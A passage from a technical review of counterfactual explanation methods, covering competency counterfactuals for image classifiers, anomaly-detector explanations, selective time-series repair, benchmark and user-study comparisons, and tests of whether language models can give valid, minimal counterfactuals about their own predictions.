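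*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the two routes on anomalous inputs. It explains why an image classifier lacks confidence by producing a similar image that the classifier can handle. It measures this with a competency score, which multiplies the probability of the classifier's preferred class by an estimate of the probability that the image comes from the training distribution. A counterfactual is valid if its score is above a threshold, so the test checks whether the image has been repaired but not whether its class has changed.

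Pohland and Tomlin used two datasets. In one, a classifier identifies types of terrain in a simulated lunar landscape, such as smooth ground or the inside of a crater. In the other, it distinguishes seven German speed limits from 30 to 120 km/h. For each dataset they prepared 600 low-competency images, 100 for each of six causes: altered brightness, altered contrast, altered saturation, added noise, pixelation, and unfamiliar content. The unfamiliar content was astronauts or human-made structures in the lunar scenes and 20 km/h signs in the speed-limit images.

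They compared five methods:

- **Image gradient descent** edits the pixels to raise the competency score and penalises visible change.
- **Feature gradient descent** also edits the pixels, but penalises changes to the features that the classifier extracts from the image.
- **Reconstruction** passes the image through an autoencoder once.
- **Latent gradient descent** starts from the image's latent code and adjusts it to raise the competency score.
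- **Latent nearest neighbour** finds the most similar code among a set of ordinary images and decodes it.

The table shows the results for the speed signs. Perceptual change measures how different two images look, and a lower FID is better.

| Method | Success | Perceptual change | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0% | 0 | 29.8 | – |
| Image gradient descent | 98% | 0.01 | 83.6 | 2.9 |
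| Feature gradient descent | 96% | 0.02 | 80.1 | 5.4 |
| Reconstruction | 75% | 0.49 | 8.7 | 0.01 |
| Latent gradient descent | 100% | 0.47 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Latent nearest neighbour | 91% | 0.53 | 9.2 | 0.02 |

The pixel edits made by image gradient descent almost always raised the competency score with hardly any visible change, but they made unrealistic images much less realistic. Another resemblance to adversarial examples is that these edits altered the classifier's internal features about as much as latent gradient descent did, while changing the image's appearance far less. The average similarity to the original features was 0.54 for image gradient descent and 0.56 for latent gradient descent.

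The lunar results differ in degree:

| Method | Success | Perceptual change | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0% | 0 | 10.8 | – |
| Image gradient descent | 80% | 0.02 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81% | 0.13 | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| Reconstruction | 89% | 0.59 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| Latent gradient descent | 98% | 0.59 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Latent nearest neighbour | 99.5% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.01 |

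Here the pixel edits failed on about a fifth of the images and left realism roughly unchanged. FID became slightly worse, while a related measure, Kernel Inception Distance, became slightly better. The three autoencoder methods again produced much more realistic images by making much larger changes, as expected from the distance bound.

Almost all of that change came from the autoencoder. Reconstruction alone changed the speed signs by 0.49, and the latent search that followed the competency score ended at 0.47. Some of the change is probably the blur that an autoencoder adds to any image, so 0.47 may overstate how much repair these signs needed.

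Pohland and Tomlin also found that the autoencoder methods often corrected the cause of the problem, by removing astronauts from the lunar scenes, darkening overexposed images and cleaning up noise. The pixel edits often left the cause in place and sometimes added strange artefacts. With the 20 km/h signs, the autoencoder methods replaced the 2 with a digit from a familiar speed limit. A developer can learn from this that the training data lacked such signs, but the image no longer shows the true limit. B's overdraft could be just as real as that limit, and "repairing" it would then remove a fact about B.

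This contrast is weaker evidence about random perturbation than it seems, because both pixel methods follow gradients. A random search would need many more queries and would change the input more in ways unrelated to the competency score.

The success rates also favour the generative methods, because the competency score measures how familiar an image is by how well an autoencoder reconstructs it, and the same autoencoder produces the images for reconstruction and both latent methods. FID is a more independent check, although Pohland and Tomlin calculated it against the same ordinary images from which latent nearest neighbour takes its codes.

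They then tested whether the counterfactuals helped a language model, LLaMA 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, name the cause of the low competency. This is a small model by current standards. Given only the original image, it was right 19% of the time on each dataset. Adding a counterfactual from one of the autoencoder methods raised this to 35–37% for the lunar images and 29–31% for the speed signs.

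Most of the gain was in identifying noise, which the model did in 6% of noisy lunar images without a counterfactual and in at least 73% with one. It became slightly worse at recognising pixelation, and it almost never noticed the unfamiliar speed limit. After Pohland and Tomlin trained the model on a few thousand examples, it was right at least 95% of the time with or without a counterfactual. They did not give it the pixel edits, so this test does not compare the two routes.

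### Counterfactuals for anomaly detectors

If the model being explained is an anomaly detector, a valid counterfactual is one that the detector classifies as normal. Validity and plausibility are then nearly the same, and the smallest change moves the input towards the data instead of away from it. Suppose the lender's fraud detector flags any record more than two spreads from the line. The smallest change that stops B being flagged moves it 0.29 straight towards the line, to (0.29, 0.01). This is a sensible counterfactual for the fraud detector, although the loan model still refuses the applicant, with a score of −1.13.

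Finding that smallest change can be hard because the local outlier factor (LOF) jumps when a moving point acquires a new nearest neighbour, and an ordinary gradient search can't handle these jumps. DCFO, by Amico and colleagues, divides the space into regions where a point keeps the same nearest neighbours and those neighbours keep theirs. Within each region, the LOF score changes smoothly almost everywhere. DCFO searches for the closest normal point using the formula for the current region. If the answer lies in another region, the search starts again from there.

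On 50 datasets with between 2 and 124 features, DCFO found a valid counterfactual for every outlier. BayCon, which uses Bayesian optimisation and doesn't use any information about how LOF works, had an average validity of 0.84. EACE, a genetic search designed for explaining outliers, averaged 0.38.

Two familiar kinds of counterfactual method failed altogether. DiCE's gradient search could not handle the jumps in LOF. FACE looks for a path to the wanted class through densely populated regions. This requires a chain of nearby cases, which an isolated outlier often lacks, and Amico and colleagues suggest this as one reason FACE failed.

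The simplest alternative is to move the outlier to the position of the nearest normal point, which is the equivalent, for anomaly detection, of returning a real case. Its average validity was only 0.88, and 0.41 on one dataset of radar signals, even though the method seems certain to work.

Moving an outlier onto a normal point can leave it an outlier, because the move changes the normal point's neighbourhood. LOF counts the distance to a neighbour as at least that neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest point. Amico and colleagues give an example with ten points and k = 2. After the move, the two points share one position, but the moved point is farther from its second-nearest neighbour than before. LOF therefore uses a larger distance from the normal point to the moved point, even though the actual distance is zero. This lowers the normal point's estimated density, and both points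 score 1.56, above the outlier threshold of 1.5.

When the nearest normal point does work, it usually requires a much larger change than necessary. On the diabetes data, it was 2.2 away on average, compared with 0.29 for DCFO. DCFO's counterfactuals are closer because they stop near the threshold, where they are only just normal. A user who wants a more typical example can set a stricter limit, such as 1.25 when the detector's threshold is 1.5.

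Fixing features made the task harder, as it does for B. When Amico and colleagues fixed up to half the features at random, DCFO's average validity fell from 1.00 to 0.87, and BayCon's fell to 0.73.

### When the detector is wrong about what is normal

Validity again does not guarantee plausibility if the detector has learned a poor idea of normality. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with image detectors. They train a generator to turn an anomalous image into several different images that the detector judges normal, while changing the original as little as possible. In one test, the normal images were cyan digits of any kind and the digit 1 in any colour. For one detector, the generator turned an anomaly either into a 1 of the same colour or into a cyan version of the same digit, showing two different reasons why the original was anomalous.

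The validity test compared the detector's scores for the counterfactuals with its scores for real normal images, so the ideal AUROC is 50%. The realism score was the counterfactuals' FID divided by that of the original anomalies. Leaving the anomalies unchanged would score 100%, and higher values are worse.

The two measures gave very different results for small photographs with one normal class, such as ships. Counterfactuals for a detector called HSC had a nearly perfect AUROC of 49.9% but a relative FID of 300%, so the detector accepted images that were much less realistic than the anomalies it had rejected. Counterfactuals for a second detector had a similar AUROC of 47.5% and a relative FID of 116%.

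When ships were the normal class, HSC's counterfactuals often altered the background but left the main object largely unchanged. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that HSC relies mainly on the background to recognise anomalies. Training the generator to produce realistic images did not prevent these background changes, because the training also rewarded any image that satisfied the detector. They prove that this reward moves the generator's output away from the distribution of the training data.

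For handwritten digits, the measures conflicted in the other direction. The second detector's counterfactuals were much more realistic than the anomalies, with a relative FID of 43%, but the detector still scored some of them as suspicious, with an AUROC of 72%. Liznerski and colleagues think that requiring several distinct counterfactuals may have forced the generator to produce unusual digits.

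A detector can also guide the generator badly on kinds of anomaly that were missing from the detector's training data. Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate normal digits, which were either red or the digit 1, from anomalies that were all blue. Its counterfactual for a blue 0 looked normal, but its counterfactuals for anomalies of other colours, such as a yellow 8, did not. The classifier's AUROC on all anomalies was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector trained with a broad collection of unrelated images as anomalies.

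### Repairing only the anomalous part

A full reconstruction may change the normal parts of an input along with the anomalous ones. This is a particular problem for engineers who monitor many sensors and want to know which one has failed. Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, compare full reconstruction with a selective repair. Their detector flags a stretch of sensor readings when an autoencoder reconstructs it badly. The selective method then has two steps:

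1. Choose the signals with persistently high reconstruction errors.
2. Change only those signals, following the gradient, until the detector accepts the whole stretch.

The tests used a laboratory water pump with eight signals and a truck with eleven, and included a gradient search that could change every signal. Sparsity here is the share of signals that changed noticeably, so lower is better.

| Data | Method | Validity | Sparsity | Distance |
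|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.246 |
| Pump | Gradient search, all signals | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.214 |
| Pump | Gradient search, selected signals | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.150 |
| Truck | Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.140 |
| Truck | Gradient search, all signals | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.200 |
| Truck | Gradient search, selected signals | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.156 |

Reconstruction was always valid but changed every signal, so it did not show where the fault was. Its validity is also weak evidence of a good repair, because the same autoencoder produced the result and was used to check it. The selective method changed only about a sixth of the signals. It was almost always valid on the truck but failed in a third of cases on the pump, possibly because some faults affected more signals than it selected, so changing only the selected ones could not have made the readings normal.

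In one of the truck's faults, two signals that normally rise and fall together, with a typical correlation of 0.99, no longer did because one had gone flat. The selective method changed only the flat signal and restored the correlation to 0.93, so an engineer could conclude that this sensor was broken. In a pump with an unbalanced rotor, the method lowered only the readings from two vibration sensors.

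These explanations are reliable only if the alarm that prompts them is correct. On the pump data, 36% of the stretches the detector flagged were normal. A counterfactual for a false alarm changes healthy readings and may send an engineer to look for a fault that does not exist.

Another way to leave normal readings alone is to use a diffusion model. *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that an earlier diffusion method removed anomalies well but also distorted normal parts of the series, especially peaks. The paper's own model, AnomalyFilter, is designed to change the anomalous parts and reproduce the rest closely. *AR-Pro* (2024) uses a diffusion model to repair both images and time series, after high-quality repairs proved hard to get with variational autoencoders.

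Selective repair would suit B if the savings figure is the only mistake. Changing savings to 0.5 and leaving income alone would give A's record, and the second stage of the explanation would then be A's move to (1, 1). But reconstruction errors can't show that savings is the feature to change, because moving B to the nearest point on the line lowers income and raises savings by the same amount, 0.35. A third feature that normally rises with income, such as monthly rent, could help show which value is out of place. With only these two features, the best clue is that B's income is common in the records and savings of −0.2 never occur.

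## What direct comparisons and user studies find

Researchers who propose a counterfactual method usually choose the datasets, classifier and scores for comparing it with others, so two papers can rank the same methods differently. The CEL benchmark, which Furman and colleagues released in July 2026, limits these choices by running 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data splits, preprocessing and classifiers.

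### The CEL benchmark

Furman and colleagues divided each dataset in five different ways and trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each training part. They then explained test cases that had not received the wanted prediction, and averaged the results over both classifiers. Seven of the methods explain individual classifications:

| Method | Approach | Main results |
|---|---|---|
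| DiCE | Optimises a varied set of counterfactuals | Fewest changed features; moderate density |
| CADEX | Adversarial attack with added constraints | Closest; moderate density; less reliable validity on mixed data |
| CFProto | Search guided by typical examples | Second-fewest changed features; slowest, at 474 seconds |
| C-CHVAE | Random search in an autoencoder's latent space | Near-perfect validity; high density; 12 seconds |
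| PPCEF | Search guided by a normalising flow | Near-perfect validity; high density; second closest |
| Artelt and Hammer's method | Search restricted to dense regions | Most variable validity |
| SACE | Adapts real cases, as Keane and Smyth proposed | Much more distant |

No method scored best on every measure. Wachter-style search produced close counterfactuals, but they could fall in low-density regions. PPCEF and C-CHVAE came second and third for closeness, so their high density did not require unusually large changes. The density score comes from the same kind of normalizing flow that PPCEF uses, so C-CHVAE's density result is better evidence for generative methods than PPCEF's.

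The plausibility ranking also depends on the measure. Furman and colleagues conclude that SACE stayed closest to the data manifold, although PPCEF and C-CHVAE stood out on log-density. They may have based that conclusion on the local outlier factor, which they use elsewhere to judge closeness to the manifold.

Results are more favourable to minimal change when the model predicts a number. The task was to raise each prediction by 20% of the outcome's range. Wachter-style search and CEARM, a method based on Bayesian optimisation, both missed the target by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wachter-style counterfactuals were more plausible and took 7 seconds, compared with 70 for CEARM. A small step from an ordinary case often stays near the data, while CEARM searches more widely.

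### Growing Spheres against C-CHVAE

None of the seven methods in the table draws its candidates at random around the factual in input space, but Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) include such a method in their comparison, *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*. They generated 3,000 counterfactuals per method on each of four datasets, after choosing settings that made the changes as small as possible while keeping at least 99% of the counterfactuals valid.

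They measured plausibility by the share of a counterfactual's five nearest real cases that have the wanted label, so higher is better. Each table cell gives the average distance from the factual, then this share.

| Dataset | Wachter-style search | Growing Spheres | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.009; 6% | 1.057; 14% | 0.206; 100% |
| Rice | 0.091; 18% | 0.110; 6% | 0.192; 50% |
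| Home equity credit | 0.069; 11% | 0.074; 15% | 1.524; 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.006; 29% | 0.006; 26% | 0.491; 100% |

On three datasets, Growing Spheres found counterfactuals almost as close to the factual as gradient search did, but most of their neighbours had the old label. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were farther away but had many more neighbours with the wanted label. A large change does not guarantee plausibility, however. On Adult, Growing Spheres' counterfactuals were more than 100 times as far from the factual as gradient search's and about five times as far as C-CHVAE's, yet only 14% of their neighbours had the wanted label. This may be because Adult has many categorical features, which Growing Spheres handles badly.

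Like a trust score, the neighbour score ignores absolute distance, so a counterfactual far outside the data can still score 100%.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a different distance could make the minimal-change methods more realistic. Let μ be the mean of the data and Λ the inverse of its covariance matrix. Their distance measures how far a candidate x′ is from a point m between the mean and the factual:

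(x′ − m)ᵀ Λ (x′ − m), where m = (1 − α)μ + αx.

The matrix Λ penalises changes more heavily in directions where the data vary little, and α sets the weight given to the factual. With α close to 1, the nearest approved point for applicant A is about (0.98, 0.93), the same point that search through a normalising flow reached. A minimal-change method can therefore stay near the line savings = income without a generator if the data have a simple enough shape.

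On the real datasets, the new distance helped less. For Growing Spheres, the share of neighbours with the wanted label rose from 26% to 40% on Give Me Some Credit and from 6% to 16% on Rice, but by at most two percentage points on the other two datasets. C-CHVAE still did much better on all four.

### Earlier comparisons among generative methods

Generative methods also differ greatly. Redelmeier and colleagues compared MCCE, which samples realistic rows and filters them, with other methods designed to stay on the manifold. They used the Adult data and three credit datasets. Each cell below gives the average number of changed features, then the average total change. Lower values are better for both.

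| Dataset | MCCE | REVISE | C-CHVAE | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 4.5; 0.61 | 8.4; 0.70 | 9.0; 0.95 | 8.5; 1.65 |
| German Credit | 3.6; 1.90 | 7.6; 2.28 | 10.6; 4.79 | 9.8; 6.68 |
| FICO home equity | 12.7; 1.95 | 21.7; 1.64 | 22.0; 2.08 | 19.1; 3.01 |

MCCE changed the fewest features on every dataset because its filter selects for few changes. REVISE made smaller total changes than MCCE on the FICO data, but it found counterfactuals for only 926 of 1,000 people there and 172 of 200 in the German data, and the averages leave out the rest. The comparison doesn't include a minimal-change method, so it can't show how much distance, if any, MCCE adds by keeping its counterfactuals realistic.

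An "on-manifold" method failed badly for one person in the Adult data, a 20-year-old who works 44 hours a week and has no capital gain or loss. A version of CLUE, the autoencoder method by Antorán and colleagues, suggested a counterfactual with an age of 11, a 49-hour work week and a capital loss of −62. MCCE kept the age at 20 but raised the capital gain to 34,095. Every value in MCCE's counterfactual occurs in the data, though few 20-year-olds could achieve that gain.

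The true density of a real dataset is unknown, so every plausibility score on it is an estimate. Dandl and colleagues avoided this by generating artificial data with two to 20 features from distributions they defined. They compared their two methods based on adversarial random forests with two versions of MOC, a genetic search, and with NICE, which copies values from a nearby real case one feature at a time.

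On average, the forest-based methods gave more plausible counterfactuals without large losses in closeness or sparsity. They achieved better overall trade-offs mainly on the datasets with 10 and 20 features. On one two-dimensional dataset, the version that samples directly from the forest did worse on both closeness and sparsity.

Because the true density was known, Dandl and colleagues could also test the plausibility scores against it. The forest's density estimate had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the true density, compared with 0.69 for distance to the nearest real case. A point in a sparse region can still score well on nearest-case distance, which MOC uses by default, if one real case is close by.

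### Plausibility on radar gestures

The difference in plausibility can be much larger in time series, where the measurements depend on one another. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) used their generative method, GenFacts, to explain a classifier that recognises hand gestures, such as a swipe to the left, from radar signals. GenFacts starts its latent search from the average code of several real gestures of the wanted class. It then balances getting the wanted prediction, staying close to the original gesture, and staying close to the centre of the latent space.

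A counterfactual counted as plausible if a group of isolation forests classified it as an inlier and it lay within a distance limit based on the training data.

| Method | Distance | Validity | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFProto | 1.8 | 52.5% | 0% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 28.8 | 100% | 71.9% |
| TSEvo | 50.6 | 100% | 3.1% |
| CoMTE | 63.4 | 100% | 68.8% |
| GenFacts | 97.5 | 100% | 87.5% |
| SPARCE | 450.6 | 94.5% | 0% |

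CFProto barely changed the gestures, and almost half of its results failed to flip the prediction. GenFacts had the best plausibility, but its changes were more than 50 times as large as CFProto's. Multi-SpaCE, a search without a generative model, reached 71.9% plausibility with changes less than a third as large as GenFacts'. SPARCE uses a generative adversarial network, yet none of its counterfactuals passed the plausibility test. A method's family therefore does not determine how plausible its results are.

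Plausibility also depends on the terms in the objective. When Seifi and colleagues removed the term that keeps the code near the centre of the latent space, GenFacts' plausibility fell to 68.8%, below that of Multi-SpaCE. The full version of GenFacts beats CoMTE by 18.7 percentage points, which is the paper's headline improvement, and Multi-SpaCE by 15.6 points. All the plausibility percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 32. If the test used 32 gestures, the lead over Multi-SpaCE amounts to five counterfactuals.

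### The choice of target class

Many image comparisons report one counterfactual per image, although a digit classifier has nine possible target classes for each image. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) requested a counterfactual for each of the other classes. They tested five methods on nine classifiers, with 100 images per target class, and counted a search as successful if it reached the target class within its limit.

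Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE all search the latent space of a generative adversarial network. PIECE also looks for features of the original image that would be unusual in the target class. The table compares success over all targets with the share of images for which at least one target worked.

| Method | Digits, all targets | Digits, at least one | Photographs, all targets | Photographs, at least one |
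|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |
| Wachter-style search | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| CFProto | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

On the digits, PIECE ranks slightly above Wachter-style search if only one target has to succeed, but over all targets it succeeds less than half as often. Some pairs of classes are harder than others. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Some failures came from time limits, restrictive settings or faults in the code, so these figures reflect the particular implementations as much as the methods themselves.

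Kareem and colleagues also tried a simple check on image structure, Moran's I, which geographers use to measure whether neighbouring places have similar values. For n pixels with values xᵢ and average x̄,

I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where wᵢⱼ is 1 for adjacent pixels and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. Values near 1 indicate smooth regions, values near 0 random noise, and negative values alternating patterns. When CFProto left a checkerboard pattern beside a digit, the score was 0.45, compared with 0.72 for the original image. Moran's I can detect that kind of damage, but it does not use the class, so an adversarial image that still looks like the original digit also scores well.

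The plausibility measures hardly agreed with one another. On the digits, the rank correlation between IM1 (the autoencoder ratio) and a measure of similarity to real images of the target class was 0.01. CFProto had the best IM1 and the worst score on that similarity measure. Two studies that each reported only one of these measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about CFProto.

### Learning from closest and plausible counterfactuals

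None of these scores measures what a person learns from an explanation. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested this with an online game, the Alien Zoo. Players fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants and tried to make the pack grow. They played 12 rounds, and after every second round the game showed what choices would have given better results.

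Kuhl and colleagues used a game in which one group of players saw the closest counterfactuals and the other saw plausible ones, defined as combinations present in the training data. A decision tree learned the game's hidden rule, which was that more of plant 2 increased growth only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible examples to work better because players would learn from them what the data look like. They recruited 100 people and analysed 74 after quality checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group ended up with larger packs, but the gap was significant only in the last two rounds (0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations). Averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.11), but their progress over time differed significantly (p =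 0.017).

Both groups of players rated the feedback about equally helpful, took similar time to decide, and were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change may feel like a near miss, which motivates people, and may be easier to take in than a large one.

The result may not carry over to loans or medicine. Players knew nothing about what aliens eat, so no diet could seem unrealistic to them, whereas a loan applicant knows that savings rarely fall when income rises. Players could also choose any combination of leaves, and the same decision tree produced the feedback and determined how much the pack grew.

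The way Kuhl and colleagues built the training data matters even more. They started with every possible combination and drew a random sample so that the closest and plausible counterfactuals would differ. Because the combinations left out were just as realistic as those in the sample, the plausible group got examples that were farther away but no more realistic. The experiment is good evidence that distance makes counterfactuals harder to learn from, but it provides little evidence about how people would use advice that respects real relationships between features.

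### What people prefer

Williams and colleagues asked people on a crowdsourcing site which of two explanations they found more satisfying. The choices came from DiCE, which favours small changes, FACE, which returns real cases, and their own method, which falls between the two. They expected people to prefer FACE, but the results were mixed:

| Data | Comparisons | Result for DiCE and FACE |
|---|---|---|
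| German Credit | 430 | No significant preference |
| Adult | 573 | Slight preference for FACE (p = 0.084) |
| LUCAS (lung cancer) | 481 | Preference for DiCE (p = 0.014) |

Some of the reasons people gave contradict the assumption that fewer changes are better. For the German data, they chose an explanation for its greater detail in 28 comparisons and for having fewer changes in only two. For the Adult data, the numbers were at least 40 and eight. One respondent thought the suggested changes were too few to raise a person's income above $50,000. On LUCAS, some respondents rejected changes they considered undesirable, such as added anxiety or peer pressure, even when the changes fitted the data.

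Later work also casts doubt on closeness as a guide to what people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which common scores often did not match users' choices, followed by interviews with 43 people about their preferences. A model fitted to individual users predicted the counterfactual they preferred with 84% accuracy, an improvement of 34% over scores such as proximity.

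The clearest result in favour of a generative method comes from a user study of the radar gestures. Seifi and colleagues recorded ambiguous diagonal swipes and asked five people whether each counterfactual clearly showed how to correct the movement. The participants judged 90.4% of GenFacts' counterfactuals interpretable, compared with 38.6% for CoMTE and 5.5% for Multi-SpaCE. Multi-SpaCE had done well on the automatic plausibility test, so counterfactuals can pass an outlier check and still be hard to understand.

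Five raters is a small sample, and they judged the explanations without trying to act on them. The explanations people prefer can also differ from those that help them learn. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which counterfactuals improved people's ability to predict an AI system's decisions without reliably raising their confidence. In the Alien Zoo, the groups performed differently but gave similar ratings. A trial that gave loan applicants realistic and minimal advice, then recorded what they did with it, would be more informative than either kind of study.

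### Language models' counterfactuals about themselves

A language model can write a counterfactual for its own decision without a separate search algorithm. For example, if a clinician asks what would have made it predict a low risk of heart disease, it might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would have. Such an answer reads well, but the model might not actually predict low risk when given the same patient with that blood pressure.

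Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven language models on income, house prices and heart disease. They used only two to four features per task and asked each model to classify every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. This gave them the model's exact decision boundary, and so the closest counterfactual x* for every input. They could then calculate the unnecessary part of any valid change:

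excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*).

Zero is ideal, and 1 is the full span of the dataset. To check validity, the researchers submitted each counterfactual to the same model in a new conversation.

When Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that changed the input much more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of answers were the closest possible counterfactual.

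When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to flip the prediction. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, it fell to around 40%, although the answers that did flip the prediction had an excess distance of only 0.01 to 0.02. The share of exact matches rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The models could therefore give mostly valid answers or close ones, but none reliably gave answers that were both.

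Mayne and colleagues found that neither unstable predictions nor poor arithmetic was the main cause of these failures. Of the invalid income counterfactuals from Llama 3.3, 91% stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task, and o3 always identified the nearest of four candidates when given the distance formula. In 30 reasoning records from a DeepSeek model, they found no attempt to predict how the model itself would classify the changed input. Explicitly telling the model to make such predictions raised the validity of its counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%.

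Larger language models are better at editing a text so that their own prediction changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to edit text to reverse its own judgement of a film review, or of whether one statement follows from another. Averaged over three kinds of prompt, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

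Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but there are too many possible texts to find the smallest edit that would have worked. Their results therefore do not show that larger models find minimal counterfactuals. In their example, the model turns a "dull, predictable" film that "failed to engage" into one that is engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising, when one of these changes might have been enough.

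The conflict between validity and closeness also appeared in some of their results. Asking the largest Qwen model to name the decisive words before editing a review raised the similarity to the original text from 0.78 to 0.89 but lowered the flip rate from 94% to 83%. The same step improved both measures for the largest Llama model, so the conflict is not inevitable.

The failure rates in both studies may be out of date, because the newest models tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, are from April 2025 and well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Users can still check a language model's counterfactual by submitting it in a new conversation to see whether the prediction changes. To find out whether a smaller change would have worked, they must also test closer alternatives.
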